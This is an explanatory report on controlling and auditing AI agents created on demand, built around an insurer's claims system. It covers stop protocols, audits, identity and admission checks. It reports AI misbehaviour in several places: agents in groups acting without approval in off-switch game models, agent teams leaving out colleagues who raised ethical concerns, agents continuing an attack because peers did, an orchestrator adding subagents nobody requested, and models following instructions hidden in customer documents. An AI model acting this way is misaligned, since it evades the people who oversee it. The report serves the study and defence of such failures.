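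- Every service where the task could have a protected effect has put up its fence, after the withdrawal.
- Each service has accounted for every relevant action that it accepted before its fence, and has accepted none under the old authority since.
- Every carrier has ended, can cause nothing further, or continues under separate authority that is still valid.
- Someone has accounted for every message between services.

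Under this definition, a task can count as fully stopped even if parts of it are still running or its earlier actions haven't been undone. If the bank accepts the $400 transfer after the withdrawal but before its fence goes up, the customer keeps the money, and the task can still count as fully stopped, provided there is a receipt.

Their protocol has six steps:

1. A central ledger withdraws the authority, so that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. It also records which messages are in transit.
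2. The system finds every carrier that depends on the withdrawn authority.
3. Each service puts up its fence.
4. The system traces each carrier and message to where it ended up.
5. Each service signs a report on what it accepted, refused and still has open.
6. A combiner checks all the reports together and returns "stopped", "not stopped" or "indeterminate".

For the messages, the check in the last step is:

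messages sent = messages recorded at the withdrawal = messages accepted, refused or expired

The combiner compares them one by one, because two different errors could leave the totals equal. If a report is missing, the result is "indeterminate", no matter how long the controller waits.

The shared worker can keep working on claim 382 throughout. Work that began under A can continue only if B is enough to authorise it, and only after a new decision to use B for exactly the same remaining action. If a payment needed approval under both A and B, withdrawing A would stop it.

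Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the protocol never returns "stopped" for a task that hasn't stopped. The assumptions include a complete list of the services the task can reach and a working fence at each protected service. Zhu and Wang also prove that no method can always tell whether a task has stopped if the task can reach a service that provides neither a full list of its outstanding work nor a fence.

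The researchers tested the protocol in 17 small cases on a local system. A late action went through in two cases that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew its authority without a fence. When the system used both withdrawal and a fence, it refused the late action both times. It also refused it after a restart and when a process had outdated information. All 17 cases came out as expected, and a separate checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The tests involved no real bank, queue or email service, so they support the protocol's logic but give little evidence about whether outside companies would provide the fences and receipts it needs.

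Both designs need something like this protocol, since an agent in either can leave a message in a queue. Listing all the services should be easier for a fixed pool. But each of Design A's agents serves 400 claims, so withdrawing one claim always means separating it from the others. Most of Design B's agents serve a single claim and can end with it, though the shared deployer, bank and queues still need the full procedure.

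### Agents that each accept correction

The controls described so far all work from outside the agents. Developers can also try to build agents that accept being corrected or switched off, a property called corrigibility. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models an agent that can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would help, it has a reason to wait, because the person can block a harmful action.

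*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that this property can disappear in a group. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), examined two simpler cases. The 2026 paper mainly studies two agents that choose at the same time. The agents and the person all get the same benefit or harm from the outcome, but the agents are uncertain how large it will be. The agents know how each other's beliefs are structured, and those beliefs stay fixed. The person sometimes makes the wrong choice.

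Because the person can err, a confident agent may prefer not to ask. Let μ be the benefit the agent expects from its action, σ² the variance of its estimate and β how error-prone it thinks the person is. If the estimate follows a normal distribution, the agent waits when:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

When σ and β are both 1, an agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose two agents each expect a benefit of 0.4, one from ordering a replacement pipe and the other from booking a plumber. Either agent would wait if it were alone. But if doing both brings an extra benefit of 0.15, then if either agent goes ahead, the other can expect its own action to add 0.55. That is above 0.5, so it goes ahead as well. Both acting without approval is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent gains by changing its choice alone.

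The paper also gives an example with two countries' cyber-defence systems. Unlike in the model, the two systems' interests differ, but the example makes the reasoning easy to follow. The table shows one system's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is best (5 against 4), so each system accepts correction when it runs alone. Waiting is also best if the other system waits. But if a system expects the other to act, it does better by acting too (3 against 2). Each then gets 3, although each would have got 6 if both had waited.

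Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the benefits of the agents' actions simply add up. In that case, agents that would each wait if they were alone have no reason to stop waiting in a group of any size. They describe this exception as a knife-edge, since even a small extra benefit or cost from acting together can break it.

"Resistance" in this model means acting without approval, not disabling an off switch or fighting a shutdown. The result shows that a group can fail even if all its members pass, but not how often real groups will, because language models don't calculate payoffs as these agents do. We don't yet know what happens in larger groups when the benefits aren't additive, or when agents talk, take turns or form a hierarchy, all of which agents in a tree usually do.

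The result applies to both designs. In Design A, the insurer has only three pairs of agents to check for tasks that depend on each other. A tree of 364 agents has 66,066 pairs, and a deployer often creates agents because their work fits together. Testing each template alone would miss the problem. A parent that accepts correction might also create children that don't. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore treats "corrigible progeny" as a separate requirement, since a model in which an agent makes only one choice can't represent that agent creating others.

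Experiments also suggest that language model agents can behave less safely in groups than alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave tasks to single agents and to groups in which a manager divided up the work. When asked to build a news recommendation system, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, while 37 of 50 groups relied on a language model and almost never added explicit safeguards. In one case, agents left colleagues who had raised ethical concerns off their emails. The experiments didn't test whether agents would accept a shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to that question. Anderson reports that agents justified continuing partly because their "peers" were doing it, and that there is no evidence so far of any agent trying to stop or report the group.

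Given these results, the insurer shouldn't rely on its agents to wait. If the bank connection blocks every transfer without a recorded approval, "act" is no longer an option for the payment agent, whatever it predicts the others will do. The check has to be at the bank connection because a pause inside the agent framework may stop only one branch of the work.

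## Who answers for what a short-lived agent did?

Suppose the insurer pays $4,000 for the burst pipe when the plumber's invoice was for $400. Its staff need to know which agent caused the mistake and who authorized the payment. The payment agent sent the money, but another agent may have misread the amount. Neither agent had authority of its own, because somebody at the insurer granted all their permissions, directly or indirectly.

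In Design B, staff may not find the cause if the harness deleted the invoice reader's trace when the reader finished. They may also be unable to establish the authority if all 1,600 agents share the same bank credentials, because the bank's records then show only "claims system". Without a record of which agent created which, staff may be unable to trace the action back to a person.

Design A makes the agent easy to identify, but it can still be unclear who instructed it. Its payment agent pays about 400 customers a day from one account and might take instructions from a dozen claims managers. If it always uses the same login, the bank's records show that the agent made each payment but not which manager requested it. Without a record of the manager, it is also easier to misuse the agent as a confused deputy.

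### Can a model find the agent at fault?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can trace a failure to its source. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions that often require web searches. In 126 of them, CaptainAgent had created a team for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One's fixed, hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, marking the agent and step responsible. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

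The experts looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several, they chose the earliest. GPT-4o then searched for the same error using three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake.

Two later studies have the best results. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 5 turn each log into a graph of which steps reused earlier work, then follow the links back from the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o choose up to four suspects and judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.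 The table shows how often each method found the right agent and the right step without being given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Generated teams, agent / step | Hand-built team, agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% / 19.1% | 12.0% / 4.2% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 51.1% / 13.5% | 53.4% / 3.5% |
| One step at a time (2025) | 26.0% / 15.3% | 32.8% / 8.8% |
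| Repeated halving (2025) | 30.1% / 16.6% | 36.2% / 6.9% |
| Bakish and colleagues (August 2026) | 71.2% / 55.2% | 63.8% / 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues (October 2026) | 66.7% / 50.0% | 74.1% / 32.8% |

In 2025, none of the three methods beat random guessing at finding the step at fault in the generated teams' runs. Better models have since helped a lot. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of those runs just by reading the whole log. But the best methods still identify the wrong agent as responsible in more than a quarter of cases.

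The step is easier to find in the generated teams' runs, but this doesn't show that on-demand teams are easier to investigate. Their runs have at most 10 steps, while the hand-built team's have between 5 and 130, and the two sets contain different mixes of questions. The best method is also about eight times as accurate as random guessing on the hand-built team's runs, but only about three times as accurate on the generated teams'. To isolate the effect of the design, someone would have to run both kinds of team on the same questions and compare runs of similar length.

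Higher scores on newer tests may overstate how well models can find the error behind a real failure. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the developers of Who&When Pro made its 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into successful ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the test's single-agent runs because models already find nearly all the errors in them. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the wording of a step can reveal an inserted error. In two of the systems, a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. The classifier couldn't compare a step with earlier evidence, which an investigator of a real failure would have to do.

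Attribution tools are more useful for finding patterns than for explaining single failures. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. The insurer could count suspected errors by role in Design A or by template in Design B. It can probably afford to have people investigate single claims. If 1% of its 400 daily claims went wrong and each took half an hour to investigate, the work would take two hours a day.

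### Failures with no single decisive step

An overpayment can have more than one cause. Suppose the invoice reader misread the amount and the policy checker then failed to notice that $4,000 exceeded the policy's limit. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the overpayment. Under Who&When's rule, the invoice reader is responsible only because its mistake came first. The insurer might care more about the checker, whose job was to catch such errors.

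A test that corrects one mistake at a time can also fail to find any cause. If two agents wrongly approve a payment and one approval is enough, correcting either agent alone won't stop the payment. In Design B, the cause might also be that there was no policy checker, which only the deployer's trace would show.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a single agent and checked each for a decisive step, meaning the first change to the database that made the correct result unreachable. They found one in 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. The share varied with the type of work, from 2.3% for retail tasks to 36.4% for airline tasks. With a different agent on a newer set of telecoms tasks, it was 87.4%.

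Experts also disagree about which steps are at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many judges consider them faulty. This ranking helps developers decide what to fix first, but it is a weak basis for deciding who should pay for the damage.

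### On whose authority did the agent act?

An investigator can establish whose authority an agent acted under more reliably than cause, because the system can record that authority when the agent acts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login standards group OpenID Foundation, distinguishes two ways for an agent to act for someone. In impersonation, the agent uses the person's own access, and the service's log looks as if the person had acted. In delegation, the agent presents a credential that identifies both the person and the agent.

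Delegation can identify a short-lived agent only if each instance has its own identity. SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying running software, automatically gives each program a short-lived cryptographic identity and replaces it regularly. The insurer could use it to issue identities to its 1,600 daily agents without anyone typing a password. But SPIFFE relies on control of the computers involved, so an outside bank might be unable to check them. South adds that knowing which program is running isn't enough for an agent, and suggests also recording its model, version and capabilities.

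The credential then has to show how authority passed from one agent to the next. One common format has a field called `act`, for "actor", that names whoever is acting for the person. RFC 8693, the internet standard that defines the field, allows one `act` entry to contain another, so a credential for claim 381 could name a claims manager, the payment agent acting for that manager, and the deployer that passed the authority on. When the bank decides whether to allow the payment, though, the standard lets it consider the current agent but not the earlier ones, which are listed only for information.

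*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes stricter rules, under which a service would have to check the whole delegation chain and every link would have to follow the attenuation rule. It also recommends time limits on delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) is also a proposal, and both build on the existing OAuth and OpenID Connect standards. According to South, agents that create subagents still produce complex chains of authority without clear mechanisms for narrowing that authority at each step.

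Standing agents have their own identity problem. South points out that no widely used protocol supports one agent that serves several people with different permissions in a shared setting. If two claims managers instruct Design A's assessment agent in the same chat, even a credential that names a person may name the wrong manager. Creating a new agent for each request makes this error easier to avoid, provided each agent acts for only one person.

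Somebody also has to own each agent. Companies use a standard called SCIM to manage employees' accounts, and South describes a draft extension that would give agents entries with named owners. For Design B, a sensible rule would be that an instance has the same owner as its template, and that the deployer's owner is responsible for any role the deployer writes itself. Otherwise the translator for the stolen bicycle could act for a few minutes with nobody at the insurer responsible for its instructions.

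When an agent finishes, the insurer should cancel its identity everywhere but keep the record of it. South recommends a formal deletion that spreads to every connected system, so that nobody can use the old identity. If the deletion also removed the only link between an instance's number and its template, parent and owner, nobody could trace the number in the bank's log back to them.

Official standards for this are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its questions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task. This is close to the choice between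 the insurer's two designs.

By November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. According to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre was still taking comments to help decide the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration. In a related post, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. One is shared credentials, which the insurer can stop using without waiting for a new standard.

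### What an audit needs

An identity is useful only if the records contain enough to explain what the agent did. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, released in April, set five conditions for an audit whose verdict people can defend. An auditor must be able to answer each of these questions:

- **Action:** what did the agent do, and with what inputs and results?
- **Context:** what led up to it, including retries, approvals and handoffs?
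- **Policy:** does the record contain enough to decide whether the action broke a rule?
- **Responsibility:** which chain of people, agents and tools led to the action?
- **Integrity:** could anyone have changed the record without leaving a sign?

More logging doesn't help if the log omits the field an auditor needs. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve every payment above $1,000. If the log records every payment but doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't determine whether the $4,000 payment broke the rule. Nian and colleagues count such a case as "undecidable" rather than compliant.

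Nian and colleagues give indirect evidence that current software falls short. A scanner found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan looked for security problems, not missing audit records, and it didn't compare fixed pools with agents created on demand.

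There is more direct evidence that better records add little delay. A gate that checks each tool call and signs a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model usually takes seconds to respond. The gate stopped all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation. A system like Design B would have to add that chain to its records.

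Investigators can recover little if the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With every agent identifier removed, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% of the output to the right agent, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method also can't show who authorised an action. The insurer would do much better to keep the invoice reader's trace.

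### Can software appoint a subagent?

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. If an agent appoints another person or company to do part of the work but remains responsible to the principal for it, the appointee is a subagent. For example, a property owner's management company might hire a local firm to collect the rent.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, allows an agent to appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. The principal may give this authority expressly, or it may follow from the nature of the work or from custom. If a property owner's management company appoints a rent collector as its subagent and the collector loses the money, the company is answerable to the owner. But if the company only hires an employee on the owner's behalf, that employee is a fellow agent of the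 owner, and the company isn't responsible for the employee's conduct just because it did the hiring. English law also generally bars agents from delegating without authority, with similar exceptions.

The rule can't apply directly to an orchestrator that creates a payment agent, even though the orchestrator looks much like a company that appoints a subagent. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, because a program can't have legal rights and duties. An orchestrator has no money to compensate the insurer, and nobody can sue it. Responsibility therefore doesn't stop at the parent agent, however many agents it created.

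A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion about a single chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on how long the software ran or how many copies there were.

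The law of subagents still applies to the people and companies around the software. If the insurer hires a claims company, that company is its agent. If the claims company passes the work to a second firm, it needs authority to do so and may be answerable for the second firm's mistakes. Each firm's AI agents are that firm's tools. The subagent rule is also a useful model for designers. L3M already requires a parent to have permission to create children, and an organisation could make the parent's owner answerable for those children.

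### Duties that don't depend on the number of agents

The EU AI Act places duties on companies and public bodies for each AI system, however many agents the system runs. The "provider" develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that builds a claims system for its own use is both its provider and the organisation deploying it.

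The main duties concern systems the Act classes as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. The provider will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. It will also have to monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. The deploying organisation will have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people with enough authority in charge of oversight, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An on-demand system that deleted each agent's logs when the agent finished would probably break the six-month requirement.

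The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't mention household claims, so the burst-pipe claim probably falls outside these duties. The insurer's contract with the customer still applies, as does EU data protection law, which restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone.

A high-risk system may need a new assessment if somebody changes it in a way that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment. An organisation that makes such a change to another company's system can take on the provider's duties. A deployer that picks roles from six assessed templates should stay within the provider's plan, but it is less clear whether a deployer that writes a new role does. A provider could reduce this uncertainty by assessing the rules for creating roles in advance.

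Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance from January 2026, recommends that organisations limit the risks of agents beforehand and keep people meaningfully accountable for the agents. Neither recommendation depends on whether an agent existed before the work began. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues give more weight to who controls the agents. They use an internal claims pipeline as an example of "singular governance", in which one organisation can change or stop every agent. Both of the insurer's designs are examples of singular governance. If the payment agent began negotiating with a repair company's agent, the insurer would control only its own agents, and the two companies would need to agree in advance on shared rules and records.

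### One overpaid claim

Suppose the first agent to read the invoice misread $400 as $4,000, and no later agent noticed. The table shows where the insurer's staff would look for answers.

| Question | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the wrong amount first appear? | The intake agent's trace for claim 381 | The invoice reader's trace, if the harness kept it |
| What were the agent's instructions? | The approved version in use that day | The template version, plus what the deployer wrote for this claim |
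| Who authorised the payment? | The manager named in the credential, or nobody identifiable if all managers share one login | The manager at the start of the delegation chain, if every link is on record |
| Who owns the faulty part? | The owner of the intake role | The template's owner, or the deployer's owner if the deployer wrote the role |
| Who bears the loss at first? | The insurer | The insurer |

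In Design A, staff would also ask why the assessment agent accepted the amount, since its job was to compare the invoice with the policy. In Design B, the photo examiner might have used its cost database to estimate the repair at about $500. If the deployer received both that estimate and the $4,000 figure but ignored the difference, the deployer's owner would share responsibility for the mistake, even though another agent misread the invoice.

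The insurer can usually ask the customer to return the extra $3,600, because the law generally lets people recover money they paid by mistake. A customer who has spent it in good faith may have a defence. The insurer might also have a claim against its software supplier, depending on their contract and on whether the fault was in the supplier's software or the insurer's instructions. These rights are the same in both designs, but the insurer needs the records to enforce them.

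Good records could show an agent's authority more precisely in Design B than in Design A. If Design B's payment agent had a credential for claim 381 alone, a single entry in the bank's log could show the claim, the manager and the instance. Design A could match this if its standing payment agent also got its permissions claim by claim.

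## Can a system combine fixed rules with on-demand agents?

The five design choices are separate, so a builder can fix some and leave the others open. Existing software offers at least four ways to do this: a catalogue of reviewed templates, a check on each request to create an agent, environments prepared in advance, and templates that issue identities. Vendors and researchers document all four, and some have tested whether their software follows its own rules. There seems to be no public test of whether any of the four reduces the harm agents do.

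### A catalogue of reviewed templates

With a catalogue, staff review each role once, and the deployer can start any number of instances, but only from approved roles. The insurer then knows every photo examiner's tools and standing instructions before a claim arrives. Staff can therefore do much of the advance checking that a fixed pool allows, but they can't check in advance what the deployer writes for an individual claim.

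*AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry of agents that borrows from the registries where programmers download shared code. Each entry would list what the agent can do, what inputs and outputs it handles, and what other components it depends on. It would also need proof of origin, such as the cryptographic signature that Maven Central, a registry of Java code, requires on every item. According to the proposal, proof of origin is especially important for agents because they can connect to new tools while running. If the insurer signed its templates, its harness could refuse a payment template that somebody had edited after the review.

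A catalogue restricts the deployer only if nothing can start an agent outside it, and by default Claude Code can. According to Anthropic, when a model requests a subagent without naming a type, Claude Code starts a built-in general-purpose one, even if the developer has defined no subagents. The request fails if the session has no general-purpose subagent, so an organisation can prevent this by making that subagent unavailable. It also has to protect the template files, because Claude can write them and Anthropic suggests asking it to.

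Few developers seem to use such catalogues yet. Rombaut cites a study of 2,926 code repositories that found subagent configurations were rare. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed a wider set of frameworks and found that ways to register agents are becoming common, but enforcement is still inconsistent.

Approving every template is not the same as approving the teams built from them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a classical method for verifying components in combination. Engineers prove that each component works if its surroundings meet certain conditions, then prove that the other components meet those conditions. Language models undermine this method because they can respond differently to the same message. The paper therefore also suggests checking the messages agents send, including their type and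 order, regardless of what happens inside the agents. For example, the insurer could require a sum to be approved before any payment request is sent, whichever agents worked on the claim.

### Stored profiles without a review

*Holos* also starts its agents from stored profiles, but it fixes far less. A language model writes the profiles from combinations of a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a privacy-focused senior analyst who visualises financial reports. A model also discards combinations that don't make sense, but this step doesn't check for safety. In a test, one small server stored more than a million profiles and produced 4.7 new ones a second. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each profile would need 23.5 hours to read those produced in one minute.

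Someone who read only the profiles would also miss the tools, which the system adds later. Every agent gets tools for files and the command line, whatever its role. In the tests, each agent also got ten tools from the system's large repository. About seven of the ten typically came from one field, so the financial analyst might have three tools that had little to do with finance.

The algorithm derives its random numbers from the agent's identifier, so anyone with the same profile, tool list and settings could repeat the tool selection. A program could therefore work out each agent's tools in advance and reject dangerous combinations, although *Holos* describes no such check. A change to the tool repository could change the results.

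The system described in *Holos* runs agents in isolated containers and keeps a chain of signed records for each task. But the orchestrator can change its plan during a run. In one writing task, it added subagents to crop and adjust the illustrations, though nobody had told it to edit them. *Holos* acknowledges that such changes could make human oversight harder and calls for a check on values each time the plan changes.

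### A check on each request

An admission check examines every request to create an agent and approves, refuses or escalates it before the agent starts. The name comes from Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many computers. One of its projects, Agent Sandbox, gives agents isolated environments to work in.

Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is a real example of fixed rules. It rejects any sandbox that lacks a strong barrier between the agent's commands and the host computer, runs with administrator rights, or has no limit on memory and processing power. It applies the same rules to any helper programs inside the sandbox, because an attacker could otherwise hide dangerous settings there. In the published test run, it accepted one compliant sandbox and rejected 17 that each broke a rule.

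The tests show that the software enforces these rules, but not that agents in approved sandboxes do less harm. The rules also cover only the environment, so a payment agent with the wrong account number would pass if its sandbox had the right settings. The insurer would need further rules about templates, tools, attenuation and the number of agents per claim.

A check that evaluates each request separately can miss a harmful pattern. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) sent 500 individually valid transfer requests through two versions of a check on agents' actions. The version without a memory approved all 500, while the version that took earlier requests into account approved two, then escalated some and refused the rest.

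Creating agents on demand can weaken even a check that keeps a record of earlier actions. In another of Fernandez's experiments, several agents used the same resource, and each got its own allowance of two approved actions, so N agents had a total of 2N. If the insurer counted this way, 400 payment agents could make 800 transfers without any agent exceeding its limit. The insurer should therefore also count by claim and by bank account. But counting too broadly can block valid requests, as an earlier version of the protocol did when agents had been busy with harmless work elsewhere.

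Where the check runs also matters, because an agent may be able to bypass rules that run inside its own process. *AgentKernel* (2026) raises this problem and proposes a separate program as the only route to models, tools and storage. This program would also control the creation of agents, because an agent can't run without access to a model. Organisations may have to build some of this themselves. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two common toolkits, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK, leave it to the organisation to narrow rights when one agent hands work to another and to record which agent created which.

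A check could also rewrite a request that exceeds what the rules allow, as *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes for robots. This might work for a robot that can do the same movement more slowly. After a rewrite, though, an agent's instructions might no longer match its rights, so L3M rejects the request instead. For escalated requests, *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) lists several options, including asking for clarification, sending the case to a person and ending the interaction.

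The insurer should also keep a record of refused requests. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) records what agents propose separately from what the system carries out, to show what a model attempted. If the deployer suddenly asked for 30 photo examiners with the payment tool, the check would refuse them all, but staff would still want to know what the deployer had read that may have prompted the request.

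### Environments prepared in advance

An agent needs an environment with files, a network connection and software to run its commands. Agent Sandbox can keep a "warm pool" of these environments running before any task arrives. This saves time, because starting one takes about a second, which interrupts a conversation (Kubernetes, 2026). In Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart*, an administrator owns the template for the environments, and users only claim an environment made from it. The template can include network rules, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs*.

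A fixed pool of environments doesn't imply a fixed pool of agents. Kubernetes' *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* explains how a company can use a warm pool to run commands for Claude Managed Agents on its own computers:

1. A small program called the dispatcher takes a piece of work from Anthropic's queue.
2. It claims a waiting environment, which has no session yet.
3. It tells the environment which session to serve.
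4. The environment runs that session's commands and no others.
5. When the session goes idle, Kubernetes deletes the environment and prepares a replacement.

The simpler alternative is to use long-lived workers that each keep the same folder for every session. Deleting the environment keeps a hostile file in one session from affecting the next. But a session can contain several agents, and in Claude Managed Agents they all share one sandbox. If the insurer ran each claim as one session, a file saved by the invoice reader could still reach the payment agent.

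Other weaknesses remain. Each environment holds a key to Anthropic's service and also runs untrusted commands, so Kubernetes advises blocking nearly all other network traffic. A fault in the template affects every environment made from it. A prepared environment also isn't always fresh, because it can keep its history when the same owner reuses it. In one Kubernetes example, a reused sandbox continues an earlier conversation.

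The insurer would gain little speed from warm environments, which would save at most four seconds on a claim with four agents. If its 1,600 agents started evenly over eight hours and ran for three minutes each, only about ten would be running at a time. The insurer would gain more from deleting each environment after use, which doesn't require a warm pool. Red Hat (2026), which sells its own version of Agent Sandbox, describes warm pools as an optional performance feature, separate from the setting that isolates workloads at the hardware level.

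### Identity templates

Even when agents run in separate environments, they need separate identities so that a bank or database can identify which one is calling. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins, provides these through "blueprints", which are templates that software uses to create an identity for each agent. According to Microsoft, a blueprint can only create and remove agent identities, and the audit log records when it does so. Disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from logging in. Each blueprint also has an owner and a sponsor, so somebody is accountable for agents that exist for only a few minutes.

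Agents created from the same blueprint have separate identities but rely on the blueprint's credentials. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as any of its agents, including those in other organisations that use the same blueprint. Compass Security (2026) gives a similar warning. Because agents can't have their own credentials, an attacker can't add one to a single agent, but the blueprint becomes more valuable to steal. Datadog also notes that permissions inherited from a blueprint don't appear on the individual identities, so a reviewer who looks only at one agent's entry may underestimate its permissions.

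Adding a system for managing agents can create new weaknesses elsewhere. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw in an administrator role meant for agent identities. People with that role could take over other software accounts, some much more powerful. Microsoft had fixed the flaw everywhere by 9 April 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026).

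The insurer could also run into Microsoft's limit of 250 identities per blueprint, which applies to platforms from other companies when they act without a signed-in user. The payment template alone needs 400 a day, so the insurer would have to remove identities as agents finished or divide them among several blueprints. Creating identities in quick succession sometimes fails, and Microsoft recommends trying again. The audit logs don't mark agents as agents by default, so an investigator has to look up each identifier. The insurer should keep its own list of identities in case one has been removed before someone looks it up.

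### Should the deployer be a language model?

If every agent passes through one deployer, that deployer can enforce the catalogue, run the admission check, assign the environment and record the identity. For the same reason, an attacker who controls it can start agents in any approved role, and one mistake in its rules can affect all 1,600 agents a day.

A language model can read a claim and recognise that it needs a translator, but it is less suited to enforcing rules because it may follow instructions hidden in the customer's documents. The insurer can let the model write the request for a new agent and have ordinary code decide whether to create it. The model then never has the credentials for creating agents. The code can be short. For example, the main loop of the dispatcher for Claude Managed Agents is about 20 lines long and runs no untrusted commands. *Holos* similarly uses ordinary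 code to check the orchestrator's plan for loops and unreachable steps, but its rules cover only the plan's logic.

A hijacked model could still request approved agents and give them false information. To limit this, the code could fill in the most sensitive fields itself. For a payment, it could take the account number from the insurer's customer database and the amount from the assessment record, so the model could not change either.

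Ordinary code can also be wrong, and it will repeat the same mistake every time. Before changing a rule, staff could run the new version on last week's requests and examine every decision that differs. If the code crashes, no new agents can start. Running a second copy on another computer protects against a hardware failure, but not against a bug that both copies share.

The system could also include a small permission classifier like Noyan's. Noyan argues that the classifier needn't get larger as the agents it supervises become more capable. Its weights are a fixed file, so its behaviour stays the same until somebody replaces it, whereas a provider can update a hosted model without the insurer's knowledge. It would be safer if the classifier only made suggestions that had to pass the code's rules, because a misleading task description can still cause it to make mistakes.

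### What should a person approve?

If a person had to approve every agent in Design B, a request would arrive every 18 seconds of an eight-hour day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take more than 13 hours of work a day. Thirty seconds is long enough to check that a photo examiner has its usual tools, but not to notice a misleading instruction. Nearly all the requests would be routine, so reviewers would probably start approving them by reflex.

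Code can approve routine requests and send people only those that need a new template or wider permissions. The workload then depends on how well the standard permissions fit. If Noyan's classifiers set each agent's permissions, reviewers would have to handle the 336 agents a day that RoBERTa-large leaves without a needed permission, or 176 with Claude Haiku 4.5. At two minutes each, this would take about 11 or 6 hours a day. Another 368 agents with RoBERTa-large, or 672 with Claude Haiku 4.5, might have a permission they didn't need. No request would reveal this, because excess permissions don't stop an agent from working.

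Reviewed templates should produce far fewer exceptions. If 1% of claims need something outside the catalogue, that is four a day, and a reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in an hour. If nobody is available, the code can refuse the request and keep it for an operator, as *AGATE* (2026) does with unattended agents. Any later approval covers only that request.

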